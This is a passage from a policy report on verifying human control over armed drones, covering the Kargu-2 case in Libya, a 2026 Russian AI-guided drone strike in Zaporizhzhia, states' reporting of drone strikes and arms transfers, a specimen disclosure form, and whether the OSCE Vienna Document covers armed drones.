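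The panel's account was less definite than newspaper reports of the first killer robots. It attributed the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft *or* autonomous weapons "and other loitering munitions", so it does not establish which weapon hit whom. The next sentence describes the drones as programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but they may still have had one. Hitoshi Nasu, an international lawyer, noted in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone while operating unsupervised.

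Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence industry agency, denied the UN report. He said that the Turkish forces' procedure for the final order left no room for an autonomous attack and that a human controlled even the flight to the target. But he also said, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, insisted that an operator presses a button, EurAsian Times reported. STM had advertised the drone's autonomous attack capabilities, but UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* judges such marketing about as credible as a guilty party's denials.

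Nobody established which mode the Kargu-2 flew in, partly because the panel didn't need to know. It was monitoring an arms embargo, which Turkey broke by sending the drone to Libya, whichever mode it flew in. The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media, and gave little technical detail about the drones. Witnesses could not have identified the mode, because the quadcopter looks the same in both. The casualties are also hard to attribute because howitzers and rockets were firing in the same offensive, as Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out in the analysis that Rešlová reprints.

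Better technical information might have revealed a disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. UNIDIR observes that the drones resembled heat-seeking missiles if they merely locked on to targets and tracked them through their cameras, but that most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover them if they could tell many kinds of target apart and carry out every step of the strike. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn concluded that the Kargu-2 could attack people autonomously, but that nobody knew whether it had.

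### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

A newer case is much better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, says these are the first civilian deaths Ukraine has attributed to a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system. Investigators found a Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage. The computer's software was unencrypted and investigators could still read the object-recognition code, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

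Readable code is far better evidence than a chip, because it shows what the computer was for. But it shows only what the drone could do. To show that the software chose this target on this flight, investigators would need a log or another trace of the drone's last minutes. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone had no connection to its original operator. That alone doesn't show that the software chose the target, because a drone could also have lost its link during an attack ordered by a human.

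Ukraine also held the wreck, and it is at war with Russia, the country it accuses. An international body would want to examine the module itself and know who had handled it since July. These concerns don't make the Ukrainian account unlikely, and it is the most convincing public case so far. Russia could answer it with a recording of an operator choosing the target, if one exists.

### Enough to ask for the records

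Several weak signs can add up to a strong one when their innocent explanations conflict. If a drone with no receiver swerved after a lorry, fixed coordinates would explain only the missing receiver, and a human operator would explain only the swerve. If examiners also find readable recognition code in the drone, an innocent explanation is unlikely. Kallenborn also recommends combining evidence, and hopes that it will support economic or diplomatic sanctions. The evidence will usually be far too weak for that, and sanctions based on a chip or a rough count of operators would sometimes punish innocent states.

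Outsiders need much less certainty to ask for a sealed record. If such a scheme had covered the fighting in Libya, the treaty organisation could have requested the records of drone attacks on the retreating convoys, and the drones' operators could have shown the button press that STM's chief executive described. Random checks might have missed those attacks.

A treaty that required states to answer requests for records could also treat a failure to answer as a breach. The UN panel couldn't establish how the Kargu-2 had chosen its targets, but it found Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates in repeated breach of a Security Council resolution because they had not properly answered its questions about arms trafficking. With a similar rule for records, inspectors would not have to prove from wreckage alone that a machine had made the decision. They could not require records from a state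 that never joined the treaty, so other governments would have to decide how far to act on outside evidence alone.

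## What do states report about their armed drones and who controls them?

States report on their armed drones to the United Nations, to one another and sometimes to their own public. Mostly they report how many they buy and sell. A few have also published how often they carry out drone strikes and how many people they kill, but hardly any explain how a person controls a given type of drone. A computer chip found in a wreck would be better evidence if the drone's owner had declared beforehand what that type does by itself and what its operator decides.

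### Who owns what

The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asks all states to report each year how many major weapons they imported and exported in seven categories. Government experts updated the definitions in a report to the United Nations (2016), and unmanned combat aircraft have had a separate entry since that year. States may also choose to report their stocks and what they procured from their own factories. A country that builds all its armed drones at home and trades no major weapons can therefore file a "nil report" and still count as a participant.

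The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, received reports from 75 states in 2025 and 71 in 2024, out of 193 members (UNODA, 2026). Paperwork probably isn't what deters the smaller states, since a state that expects to trade nothing can tick a box that covers three years, and 175 states have reported at least once. The Register is more useful than the turnout suggests, because the largest arms exporters report fairly consistently and a seller's report also shows what the buyer received, even if the buyer files nothing.

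Reporting is compulsory under the Arms Trade Treaty, which had 118 parties in August 2026, according to *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026). *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) lists 70 reports on trade in 2025 from the 115 states that were required to report, or 61%. Only 41% reported on time. At the same stage of the reporting cycle, the rate was 72% for 2015, and it has stayed between 54% and 64% for the years since 2017. Late reports keep arriving for years, and they have raised the 2015 rate to 87%.

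States kept 30% of their treaty reports for 2025 from the public, up from 8% for 2015. Outsiders can read roughly 49 of the 115 reports they might expect for 2025. Researchers at the Stimson Center (2025) can therefore compare only the public reports with entries in the UN Register.

Both instruments count aircraft, so a sale of twelve drones that fire only on an operator's command would produce the same entry as a sale of twelve that pick their own targets.

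### How long American strike figures lasted

The United States has started and stopped publishing figures on drone strikes more than once. In March 2013, US Central Command removed them from its monthly summaries of the air war in Afghanistan. It said the figures were "disproportionately focused" on the use of weapons, which occurred in only 3% of drone sorties, according to Reuters' *U.S. Air Force stops reporting data on Afghan drone strikes* (2013).

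In July 2016, President Obama ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish a yearly count of strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", which at the time meant outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The count had to include the combatants and non-combatants killed and, where feasible, explain why official figures differed from those of outside groups. The first release, described in Zenko's *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, listed 473 strikes and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths from 2009 to 2015. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) was the second, and listed 53 strikes, between 431 and 441 combatant deaths and one non-combatant death. Neither release separated drone strikes from strikes by piloted aircraft.

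Jessica Purkiss, of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported that the Bureau recorded 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan in 2016. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence identified no discrepancies between its own figures and "credible" reports from non-governmental organisations. Because the Office gave no breakdown by country, outsiders could not tell which reported deaths it had rejected.

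There was no third release. The Trump administration ignored the May 2018 deadline, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump cancels report on civilian deaths in drone strikes* (2019), and in March 2019 it revoked the reporting section of Obama's order, leaving the rest in force. The White House's *Executive Order 13862* (2019) noted that Congress now required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year, and the administration called the older duty "superfluous", according to the BBC's *Trump revokes Obama rule on reporting drone strike deaths*. But the revoked section covered strikes by every part of the government, including the CIA, as Human Rights First's *President Trump Revokes Reporting Requirement on Lethal Strikes* objected, whereas Congress's rule covers military operations.

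Congress still requires the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, to report civilian casualties each year. The department sent its latest report in August 2026, three months after the legal deadline. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to operations in 2025, all from three strikes in Yemen. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents there. The report gives the date, place and casualties of each strike, but it lists the type of operation only as "Air", so readers can't tell whether a drone or a fighter jet carried out the attack or what its crew decided.

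The totals also depend on whom the department counts as a civilian. It found no civilian casualties from its operations in the Western Hemisphere, where American attacks on boats killed more than 120 people in 2025, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The Trump administration says the dead were "narcoterrorists", while The Intercept calls them civilians. For Yemen, the article cites the Yemen Data Project's count of at least 238 civilian deaths.

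The department estimates that the report cost about $2,450 to produce. Investigating each strike costs far more, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who do this work. One official told The Intercept that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's components had stopped funding the platform that manages civilian-harm data, as The Intercept (2026) had reported in May.

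Statements on individual strikes have become shorter too. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts a record 132 American strikes in Somalia in 2025, but notes that US Africa Command's releases no longer assess casualties and sometimes omit the location. A spokesman for the command, quoted in *AFRICOM Says It Won’t Share Info on Casualties in Somalia Strikes*, said that shorter releases would be the norm until a new policy arrived and that quarterly reports on civilian casualties would continue. Long War Journal also mentions that local commanders can now authorise strikes, which earlier administrations had decided centrally. A table of casualties does not show this change in who controls the attacks.

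The American record suggests that a reporting duty lasts longer when it is set by statute than by presidential order. A statute offers less protection if the government keeps reporting but collects less information.

### Britain stops answering

The British figures had an even weaker basis, because they depended on the Ministry of Defence's willingness to answer questions. For more than a decade, the campaign group Drone Wars UK used freedom of information requests to obtain regular statistics on the Royal Air Force's armed Reaper drones. In January 2023 it sent its usual questions, and the ministry refused to answer most of them.

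Drone Wars UK's *MoD abruptly ends responding to FoI requests on UK drone operations* (2023) reports that the ministry's earlier answers to freedom of information requests showed drones carrying out between a third and a half of British air strikes in some periods. The ministry used to insist that its drones mainly gathered intelligence. The answers also revealed strikes that its press releases had left out.

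Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK lost his appeal to the First-tier Tribunal in *Cole v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024). The ministry's witness, Group Captain Redican, argued that British aircraft now made so few strikes that each was less "hidden in the noise". He said Russia could combine monthly totals with other intelligence and gradually work out the air force's tactics. The ministry had no evidence that earlier releases had done any harm, but the judges accepted that it was assessing future risk. They also observed that Cole's own analysis showed how the data allowed "gaps and inconsistencies to be identified", which made it useful to an enemy as well as to the public.

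The ministry still publishes total missions, flying hours and statements about some strikes. Its list for the first half of 2025, *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2025), contains one Reaper strike, on 25 February. A Reaper also killed a man on a motorcycle on 10 June, but the ministry did not add that strike when it last updated the list on 30 June. Drone Wars UK's *The UK's forgotten war* (2025) says the public knows of the June strike only because a ministry spokesperson told *The Sun*.

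Britain would find it hard to publish casualty figures even if ministers wanted to. Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026) reports that a study for the Ministry of Defence found that it keeps no central register of civilian harm and has no formal system for tracking or investigating it. The UK has acknowledged killing one civilian in ten years of bombing Islamic State. Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* (2026) reports that another tribunal let the ministry withhold its documents on that case but criticised the lack of any published procedure.

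The ministry is much more open about which drones it owns. It told Drone Wars UK that it had received nine of the 16 Protector drones ordered to replace the Reaper.

### Rules, recommendations and declarations

Governments are not obliged to report how people control their weapons. The US has published its directive on autonomy, which sets requirements for American weapons in general. States are also expected under international law to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. But *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that only 15 to 20 states were known to carry out such reviews, and states don't have to publish the results.

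States' statements at the UN are voluntary and tend to be general, like Russia's declared commitment to human control. Governments have often left direct questions unanswered. In 2013 Ben Emmerson, a UN special rapporteur, asked them for their views on eight disputed legal issues about drone strikes. According to UNIDIR, he had received no formal answers by February 2017. Only five European Union governments were willing or able to respond to a questionnaire from researchers.

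The institute held four meetings with officials, military experts, academics and campaigners before it made its recommendations. It wanted states to fill in the existing reports properly, and suggested exchanging information about drone bases, personnel and exercises as a confidence-building measure. For each strike, states could publish:

- the location, and the identity and affiliation of the intended target
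- the criteria for selecting targets and a description of the evidence
- the legal basis
- the number of casualties, with civilians counted separately
- the weapon system

The institute proposed that the General Assembly set up a group to turn this into common standards, with a resolution as early as 2018. The Assembly does not appear to have set up such a group. One smaller idea, better sharing of information between the Arms Trade Treaty and the UN Register, has made some progress. Nijs shows that 41 of the 70 states that reported on 2025 let the treaty secretariat pass their reports to the UN, compared with 31 of 80 for 2021. The treaty's members introduced that option to reduce what UNODA calls "reporting fatigue", so the study may have had little influence on this progress.

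Even if states had adopted the whole list, other governments would have learned whom a drone attacked and why, but not what the operator did. The study dealt mainly with targeted killings by remotely piloted aircraft. Critics of those killings worried about whether the human decision was legal, and had little reason to doubt that a human had made it.

Two political declarations add little to what states report. One, a joint declaration on the export and later use of armed drones, was led by the United States in October 2016 and had 53 signatories by August 2017. It supports "appropriate voluntary" transparency measures on exports, including reports through existing channels, with due regard to national security. It does not call for reports on use. UNIDIR thought Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia were unlikely to join, and found the plans for carrying it out vague. The declaration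 remains a statement of principles and does not seem to have led to any agreed standards.

Nearly 60 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) by late 2024. They commit to releasing appropriate information about how they implement it, but each state decides what is appropriate, and there is no common form or timetable. The declaration also calls for a state's own defence personnel to be able to examine the design and documentation of its military AI, which is sensible engineering but doesn't inform anyone abroad.

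### What an entry on human control could look like

A useful report would describe each type of drone specifically enough that later evidence could contradict it. The entry below illustrates this with an invented drone, since no state files anything like it. States could attach such entries to the UN Register, or share them regionally alongside the Vienna Document's annual exchange.

| Question | Specimen answer (invented) | Evidence that could contradict it |
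|---|---|---|
| Type and number | Reusable drone with four missiles; 60 in service on 1 January | Inspectors or satellites find more |
| Functions done by software | Navigation; detecting, tracking and identifying vehicles; ranking up to five of them | Code in a recovered drone also selects targets |
| Point of human approval | The operator selects one vehicle and gives a separate command for each missile | A record shows one command followed by two launches |
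| Automatic attack mode | None in any software version in service | A drone fires without a command |
| Drones per operator | At most two in flight, and one during an attack | Ten drones attack at once from a unit with four operators |
| Link lost before the command | The drone breaks off and flies home | A drone attacks a new target after jamming has cut its link |
| Link lost after the command | A missile already in flight continues; the drone launches no more | The drone launches a second missile during the same loss of contact |
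| Recording | Screen video, commands and operator's identity, from the target's first appearance until after impact; kept for five years | The state cannot produce a record from last year |
| Changes | The state reports any change to these answers within 60 days | A new mode appears in combat before any notice |

The form avoids the word "control" because a state could define it broadly, much as the Pentagon's total for the boat strikes depends on its definition of a civilian. If an officer only switched on a drone in the morning, a state could still report that "a human is always in control", but it could not accurately report that "the operator selects one vehicle".

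If a state reported how many drones one operator can handle, outside observers would not have to guess, as they did in the earlier example of 48 groups of drones and ten operators. Under a declared limit of two groups per operator, the ten operators could have handled at most 20 groups, and the state would have to explain the other 28. Operators elsewhere might have controlled some of those, so observers would also need to know which units took part.

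Loss of contact requires two separate questions, one on whether a weapon can complete an attack if it loses its link after a human command, and one on whether it can attack without a command. In the first case it may only be carrying out a human decision, whereas in the second the weapon itself decides to attack.

### Secrecy, self-description and false comfort

Armed forces would object most to answering questions about lost links, and most would probably accept those on type, approval and recording sooner. An enemy who knows that jamming sends a drone home has an easy defence against it. States could reduce this risk by leaving out how many seconds the drone waits, or by showing their answers only to other governments, as many already do with their Arms Trade Treaty reports. Neither would fully satisfy an officer like Redican, who wanted to protect "every scrap of information". His argument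 applies only partly, because a yearly description of a drone type contains no dates, places or numbers of attacks, and so doesn't reveal the rhythm of a campaign as monthly statistics do. But it does directly describe procedures, which the British ministry feared an enemy might infer.

Another objection is that states would describe themselves favourably. Nobody could confirm from the form that a drone has no automatic mode, and a state that planned to cheat would give the same answers as an honest one. A cautious state might also declare a limit so loose that no evidence could contradict it, such as 50 drones per operator. Other governments would still learn from that answer that one person might be supervising 50 armed aircraft.

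Outsiders can still find mistakes and omissions in what states report about themselves when the information is specific. Cole compared the British statistics with the ministry's statements on individual strikes and found gaps, and the ministry confirmed that the missing information had been "omitted in error". US Africa Command had long acknowledged that a strike in Somalia in April 2018 killed a woman and a child, which gave civil society groups an official count to challenge. After they supplied more information, the command reviewed the footage again, conducted more interviews and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

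The Pentagon's latest report gives two different counts for a strike near Saada in Yemen on 28 April 2025. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while the paragraph below lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 deaths fits only the table, so the paragraph probably reverses the two figures. Readers can spot the discrepancy because the department published figures for each strike. Purkiss could not check the intelligence office's 2016 figures in this way because the office published only single worldwide totals.

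Entries would be more useful if states also kept sealed records. Until a treaty sets a rule for human control, a state's own declaration could serve as a provisional rule. If a state declared that an operator selects every target, inspectors could check a random sample of its records against that declaration. Without the declaration, inspectors could see what the operators did but would have no rule to check it against.

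The risk of false comfort is harder to address. A government that reads "no automatic attack mode" in a neighbour's entry every year may stop looking for one, though the neighbour could install it within hours. Even an honest entry can become outdated and mislead, because software changes much faster than yearly reports. The duty to report changes helps only with honest states. Governments would therefore do better to check the claims in an entry than to rely on them, and they would need somewhere to raise discrepancies. The UN Register stores whatever states submit, but has no procedure obliging them to answer each other's questions about entries.

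## What does the Vienna Document make states disclose, and does it cover drones?

Unlike the UN Register, the Vienna Document lets governments question one another's figures and send officers to check some of them. It grew out of the fear that a military exercise might hide a surprise attack or appear to. In 1983, according to the OSCE, Soviet forces went on higher alert because a large NATO exercise looked like it might be cover for a nuclear strike. Governments on both sides agreed on the first confidence-building measures in Helsinki in 1975, expanded them in Stockholm in 1986, and combined them with new ones in Vienna in 1990.

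The current version is the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011). Its commitments are political, so a state that ignores them does not violate a treaty. They apply to forces in a zone that covers Europe, including Russia as far as the Urals, and Central Asia, but not North America. If a crew in Nevada flew an American drone from a base in Italy, only the drone would be in the zone.

### What states exchange every year

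By 15 December, each state sends all the others a description of its forces, valid from 1 January. It lists units down to brigades, regiments and air wings, with their locations, authorised strength and how many major weapons of each type they hold. For land forces, major weapons include battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery of 100 millimetres and above, and helicopters. For air forces, they are combat aircraft and helicopters.

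An annex to the Vienna Document lists the technical data that states must supply for each type of weapon. For a new tank, these include the calibre of the main gun, the weight and whether the tank can float. For a combat aircraft, the annex requires only the type, the national name and, if the type is new, any weapons built into it. States also supply photographs of each type from the side, the front and above. None of the required data covers a weapon's software or its operators.

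Each state separately reports its defence policy and doctrine, its plans for its forces, its past spending and its budget. Other governments have two months to send questions about this report, and the state must make every effort to answer them.

### One new drone, from plan to visit

Suppose a state plans to station 24 new armed fixed-wing drones at an airfield, starting in May 2027, and reports them as combat aircraft. (Whether the document requires this is a separate question.) By 15 December 2026, it has to tell the other states the drone's name, the total number it plans to deploy in 2027, and whether the drones will replace older aircraft or add to them. If possible, it also names the air wing that will receive them. It provides the technical data and photographs with this first announcement or, at the latest, when the first drone arrives.

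The air force must demonstrate the drone to representatives of all the other states within a year, so by May 2028, unless another state has already deployed the same type in the zone. The visitors see the aircraft, but the host doesn't have to show them the control station or explain what the software does.

By December 2027 the wing has received 18 of the drones, and the yearly exchange lists them. Another government can check that number by making an evaluation visit. Its officers hear a briefing from the wing's commander and see the drones where the wing normally keeps them. The Vienna Document also allows inspections, which cover an area instead of a unit.

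| | Evaluation visit | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check the yearly data on one unit | Look for military activity in an area that the state should have announced |
| Most a state must accept in a year | One for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 | Three |
| Notice | At least five days | At least 36 hours |
| Largest team | Three | Four |
| Time on site | One working day | 48 hours |

A state that reports 130 units must accept three evaluation visits a year, an average of one visit per unit about every 43 years. Visitors can choose the units that interest them, such as a wing with a new drone, but no government may visit the same unit twice in a year.

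The small size of inspection teams is another limitation. Schaller (2018), in *Back to the Future*, suggests larger teams, which could split up to cover more ground and bring observers from other countries. Inspectors also have no right to enter military aircraft or vehicles, or places where the host normally restricts access, so the officers could confirm that there are 18 drones on the airfield but could not look inside them.

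Every participating state with air combat units must also open an air base to visitors from all other participating states at least once every five years. The host chooses the base, so it can pick one without new drones.

### Exercises, alarms and accidents

States must announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead. According to *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), this applies to land-force exercises with at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the state must also invite observers. The announcement must mention the air force if it will fly 200 or more sorties, but sorties alone do not make an exercise notifiable, so an army could practise with 500 soldiers and 1,000 drone flights without announcing it.

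Schaller lists several ways a state can avoid the rules even when it exercises large conventional forces. It can split an exercise into parts that each stay below the thresholds, because the thresholds apply only to troops under a single operational command. It can add paramilitary forces, which do not count toward the thresholds, or hold the exercise on the edge of the zone. It can also hold a snap exercise without warning its own troops, in which case it only has to announce the exercise when it begins.

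A government worried by another state's exercises or troop movements can ask for an explanation under a separate procedure for "unusual military activities". The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy the government that asked, it can call a meeting with that state or with all 57 participating states.

Governments used the document heavily during the 2014 Ukraine crisis. Shakirov reports that by the end of October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification activities in Ukraine, and 11 states had taken part in five in Russia. Ukraine also invited foreign officers to visit in order to dispel concerns, but unidentified armed men stopped them from entering Crimea. When Russian forces gathered near the border in 2021, Ukraine asked for an explanation. Russia insisted that it had no obligation to give one, but accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod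 regions (Rosa Hernández 2023, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*).

In early 2022 the Baltic states asked Belarus how many troops were taking part in the exercise Union Resolve and when they would leave. The US State Department (2025) says that Belarus did not consult in good faith and failed to properly announce the concentration of Russian troops, who were preparing to attack Ukraine. The procedure drew attention to a build-up that Belarus and Russia would not explain, but it could not make them answer. Graef notes that no state has used it since March 2022.

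Under the document, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident should also quickly explain to the other states what happened. This rule does not depend on the list of major weapons, so it can apply to any drone. Graef describes a case that fits the rule from March 2023, when a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone near Crimea and the US Air Force crashed the drone into the Black Sea.

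### Is an armed drone a combat aircraft?

Schaller writes that drones are "completely excluded" from the Vienna Document but cites no paragraph. The document's lists of weapons indeed never mention drones. Schaller also recommends adding drones to the equipment that states report, which would be unnecessary if everyone agreed they were already included.

The opposite reading, that the document covers armed drones, has no prominent advocate, but the wording gives it considerable support. States must report "combat aircraft", and the document neither defines the term nor requires a pilot on board. The equipment annex doesn't require information about a crew either. To leave its missile-carrying drones out of the exchange, an air force would have to assume that "combat aircraft" means crewed aircraft, although the word "crewed" doesn't appear in the text.

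Governments negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the *CFE Treaty* (1990), in parallel with the first Vienna Document. The treaty defines a combat aircraft as one with fixed or variable-geometry wings that is "armed and equipped to engage targets" with missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons. This definition does not mention a pilot, and a Reaper armed with missiles meets it. Although the Vienna Document does not adopt the definition, the definition shows what "combat aircraft" meant to many of the people who drafted both texts.

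Negotiators often choose general words so that a text will cover later models, so the Vienna Document could apply to armed drones even though probably nobody in 1990 was thinking of them. The UN Register is ambiguous on this point. Governments thought it necessary to add an entry for unmanned combat aircraft, which could mean that the existing wording didn't cover them, but they placed that entry in the same category as crewed combat aircraft.

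How air forces fill in the forms would be better evidence. Governments don't routinely publish the yearly exchange, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them list their armed drones. If all of them had left their drones out for years without complaint, that practice would support Schaller's reading, even though the words more naturally mean something else.

The reading based on the wording covers only some drones, because states report combat aircraft only for air formations and air combat units. A footnote defines an air combat unit as one in which most of the aircraft are combat aircraft, so a wing with ten armed drones and 14 transport planes doesn't qualify. For army brigades, the list includes helicopters but not combat aircraft. If the air force in the example transferred its 24 drones to the army, the country might therefore no longer have to report them, even though it still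 had them.

The Vienna Document's list leaves out almost all the small drones that Russia and Ukraine lose in large numbers. A one-way explosive drone is closer to a missile than to an aircraft that carries missiles. One could stretch the term "helicopter" to include quadcopters that drop grenades, since they have rotors, but every brigade would then have to count hundreds of cheap machines that it might lose within a week. Armed drone boats are excluded because, as Schaller notes, the document does not cover naval forces.

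Schaller's conclusion is therefore right for most drones now in use but too broad for the largest ones. The Vienna Document's wording supports counting a reusable, fixed-wing armed drone that belongs to an air combat unit. Governments could start reporting such drones this December without anyone's permission, but they could also leave them out by citing the lack of an explicit rule.

### More than a hundred proposals, four changes

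States could settle the question by adding a sentence to the document, but this would need consensus among all 57 in the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation. The Forum can amend individual provisions at any time through decisions known as Vienna Document Plus. It is also supposed to hold a special meeting at least every five years to update and reissue the whole text. According to the OSCE's *Key documents*, states have reissued it four times, in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011.

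Although the 2011 reissue of the Vienna Document was the first in twelve years, it dealt mostly with details, such as the accuracy of units' coordinates, the choice of air bases for visits, and the timing of inspections and demonstrations (OSCE, 2011).

Graef counts more than 100 amendments proposed since then, of which the Forum has adopted four minor ones. Shakirov dates all four to 2012 and 2013 and attributes two to Russia. One of those two changed the length of visits to air bases. The other requires a state to announce at least one smaller exercise each year if it has none large enough to reach the thresholds.

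Governments disagree about the purpose of updating the Vienna Document. Shakirov explains that NATO members wanted more transparency about Russian military activity and thought the document could be updated without a wider settlement. Russia wanted that settlement first, including normal military relations with NATO and talks on limits for conventional forces. It saw little reason to open its exercises to closer scrutiny while its own concerns were unresolved.

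The largest attempt to update the Vienna Document came in 2019. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) says that Germany and 33 other states, including all NATO members, proposed a package of changes, which Russia "categorically rejected". The Foreign Office blames Russia for the failure to update the document since 2016, which is fair for those years, but Western governments had earlier chances. Shakirov says that they gave the document little priority in the 2000s, and that some refused to negotiate on it after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007. Schaller also attributes the lack of political will to NATO countries at first and only later to Russia.

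Graef reports that Russia blocked the agendas of several Forum meetings in 2023 and 2024, so those meetings never took place. Most NATO and EU members have declined to discuss confidence-building measures with Russia and Belarus while the fighting in Ukraine continues.

### Who still takes part

The Vienna Document remains formally in force for all 57 states, but Russia last sent its yearly data in December 2021 and has not resumed the inspections it halted in January 2022. The German Federal Foreign Office dates Russia's permanent retreat from the document to March 2022.

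Russia explained why it stayed out of the 2023 exchange in a letter that Rosa Hernández obtained. The Czech Republic had stopped meeting its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine had said that it would not take part. Russia argued that any data it sent to the other states would also reach both countries. Its defence minister at the time, Sergei Shoigu, had already complained that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence. Russia sent a similar refusal in January 2024.

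Ukraine's status is less clear. An official from one OSCE state told Rosa Hernández in early 2023 that 50 states had sent their data and listed Ukraine among four that were merely late. Graef wrote two years later that Ukraine had stopped taking part in the exchange. The US State Department does not list Ukraine among the states that failed to keep their commitments in 2024. A country under invasion has an obvious reason not to report where its brigades are, and Washington may have chosen not to object.

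The State Department names four states that failed that year: Russia; Armenia, which has sent no data since its figures for January 2020; Kyrgyzstan, whose last figures are from 2014; and Uzbekistan, whose last are from 2003. Kyrgyzstan has also been disconnected from the network that carries the messages. The best news in the American report also comes from Central Asia, where Turkmenistan sent its data and accepted every inspection, and Tajikistan let Greek and American inspectors in despite an official pause.

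Poland still had a pandemic-related pause on inspections at the end of 2024, although it voluntarily invited observers to a military activity. No state tried to inspect Poland, Armenia or Russia that year. The US State Department found that Azerbaijan kept all its commitments in 2024, but the German Federal Foreign Office wrote in December 2025 that Azerbaijan implements the Vienna Document only to a limited extent.

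Inspections and visits continue elsewhere. The German Federal Foreign Office says many measures take place across the rest of the OSCE area, some under bilateral arrangements. The OSCE's Astana website describes a three-day seminar where officials discussed lessons from recent inspections and good practice in verification. But most of this activity is between governments that have little reason to fear one another.

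The Vienna Document encourages states to hold seminars on military doctrine, where senior officers explain how their forces plan to fight. These would be an obvious place to discuss drones. The OSCE describes the seminars as taking place every five years and held the eighth online in 2021, so the ninth was due in early 2026. Holding one requires consensus in the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, and it is not clear from public records whether the ninth took place.

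In the December 2024 exchange, Russia, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan again failed to send their data. No comparably detailed account of the December 2025 exchange appears to be public. The next data are due on 15 December 2026, and Russia has given no sign that it will send any.

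## How could human control be added to the Vienna Document?

If every state listed its armed drones as combat aircraft this December, the others would know how many there were, but not who decides when one attacks. Researchers have suggested several ways to fill that gap, but OSCE states have adopted none of them. Two of the main proposals won prizes in an essay competition for students and recent graduates that the OSCE ran with research institutes, which suggests how little official work exists.

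### What states could tell one another

Egel (2021), in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, is mainly concerned with misunderstanding. A weapon that reacts in a fraction of a second leaves people little time to correct its mistakes, and another government may take a mistake for a deliberate act. Diplomats at the CCW concentrate on weapons that select targets and fire without human involvement. Egel wants the OSCE to deal with the much larger group of weapons in which software performs some functions and a person can still intervene, including air-defence systems, armed drones and the devices that protect armoured vehicles from incoming rockets.

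States would list these weapons in a register separate from the yearly exchange, which does not distinguish them from manually operated ones. Egel cites a 2017 study by Boulanin and Verbruggen, who found 381 types in public sources. Because the category is so wide, other governments would learn little about any one weapon from its entry, but they would know what to ask about.

Egel's most useful measure is an exchange of information on how people control each weapon. A state would say whether software handles navigation, target selection or the decision to engage, and whether a person has to approve an attack or can only override it. The specimen entry on human control shown earlier covers much the same information in more detail. Egel expects the exchange to show that operators "remain fully in control", but an honest answer might show that they do not.

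In *Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability*, a memo that followed a private workshop of experts and officials, Favaro (2022) suggests a similar voluntary exchange through a modernised Vienna Document. Favaro also asks whether AI-enabled weapons could carry something like a nutritional label, to show people who work with them whether the weapons have an autonomous capability.

Egel also proposes that states exchange doctrine, such as a rule that software may select buildings as targets but never people. The Vienna Document already asks states for their military doctrine but doesn't specify how much detail to give, so a state can leave such rules out. Doctrine can be stricter than the technology, since a force may forbid its drones from selecting people even if they are able to, and a commander can change it overnight.

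Finally, foreign officers would visit to watch training or to see operators step in and take control of a weapon. All four measures could form an addendum to the Vienna Document or a separate set of OSCE measures. Either would need the agreement of all 57 OSCE states. Egel thought states would find an addendum acceptable, but that was a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### One definition for 57 states

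Nadibaidze also sees information exchange as a realistic start, but wants states to go further and sign a political declaration that commits them to human control and defines it. The declaration could become part of the Vienna Document or come from a new OSCE working group. Because it would define human control instead of autonomous weapons, and apply to all conventional weapons, states could avoid the argument over definitions that has held up the CCW.

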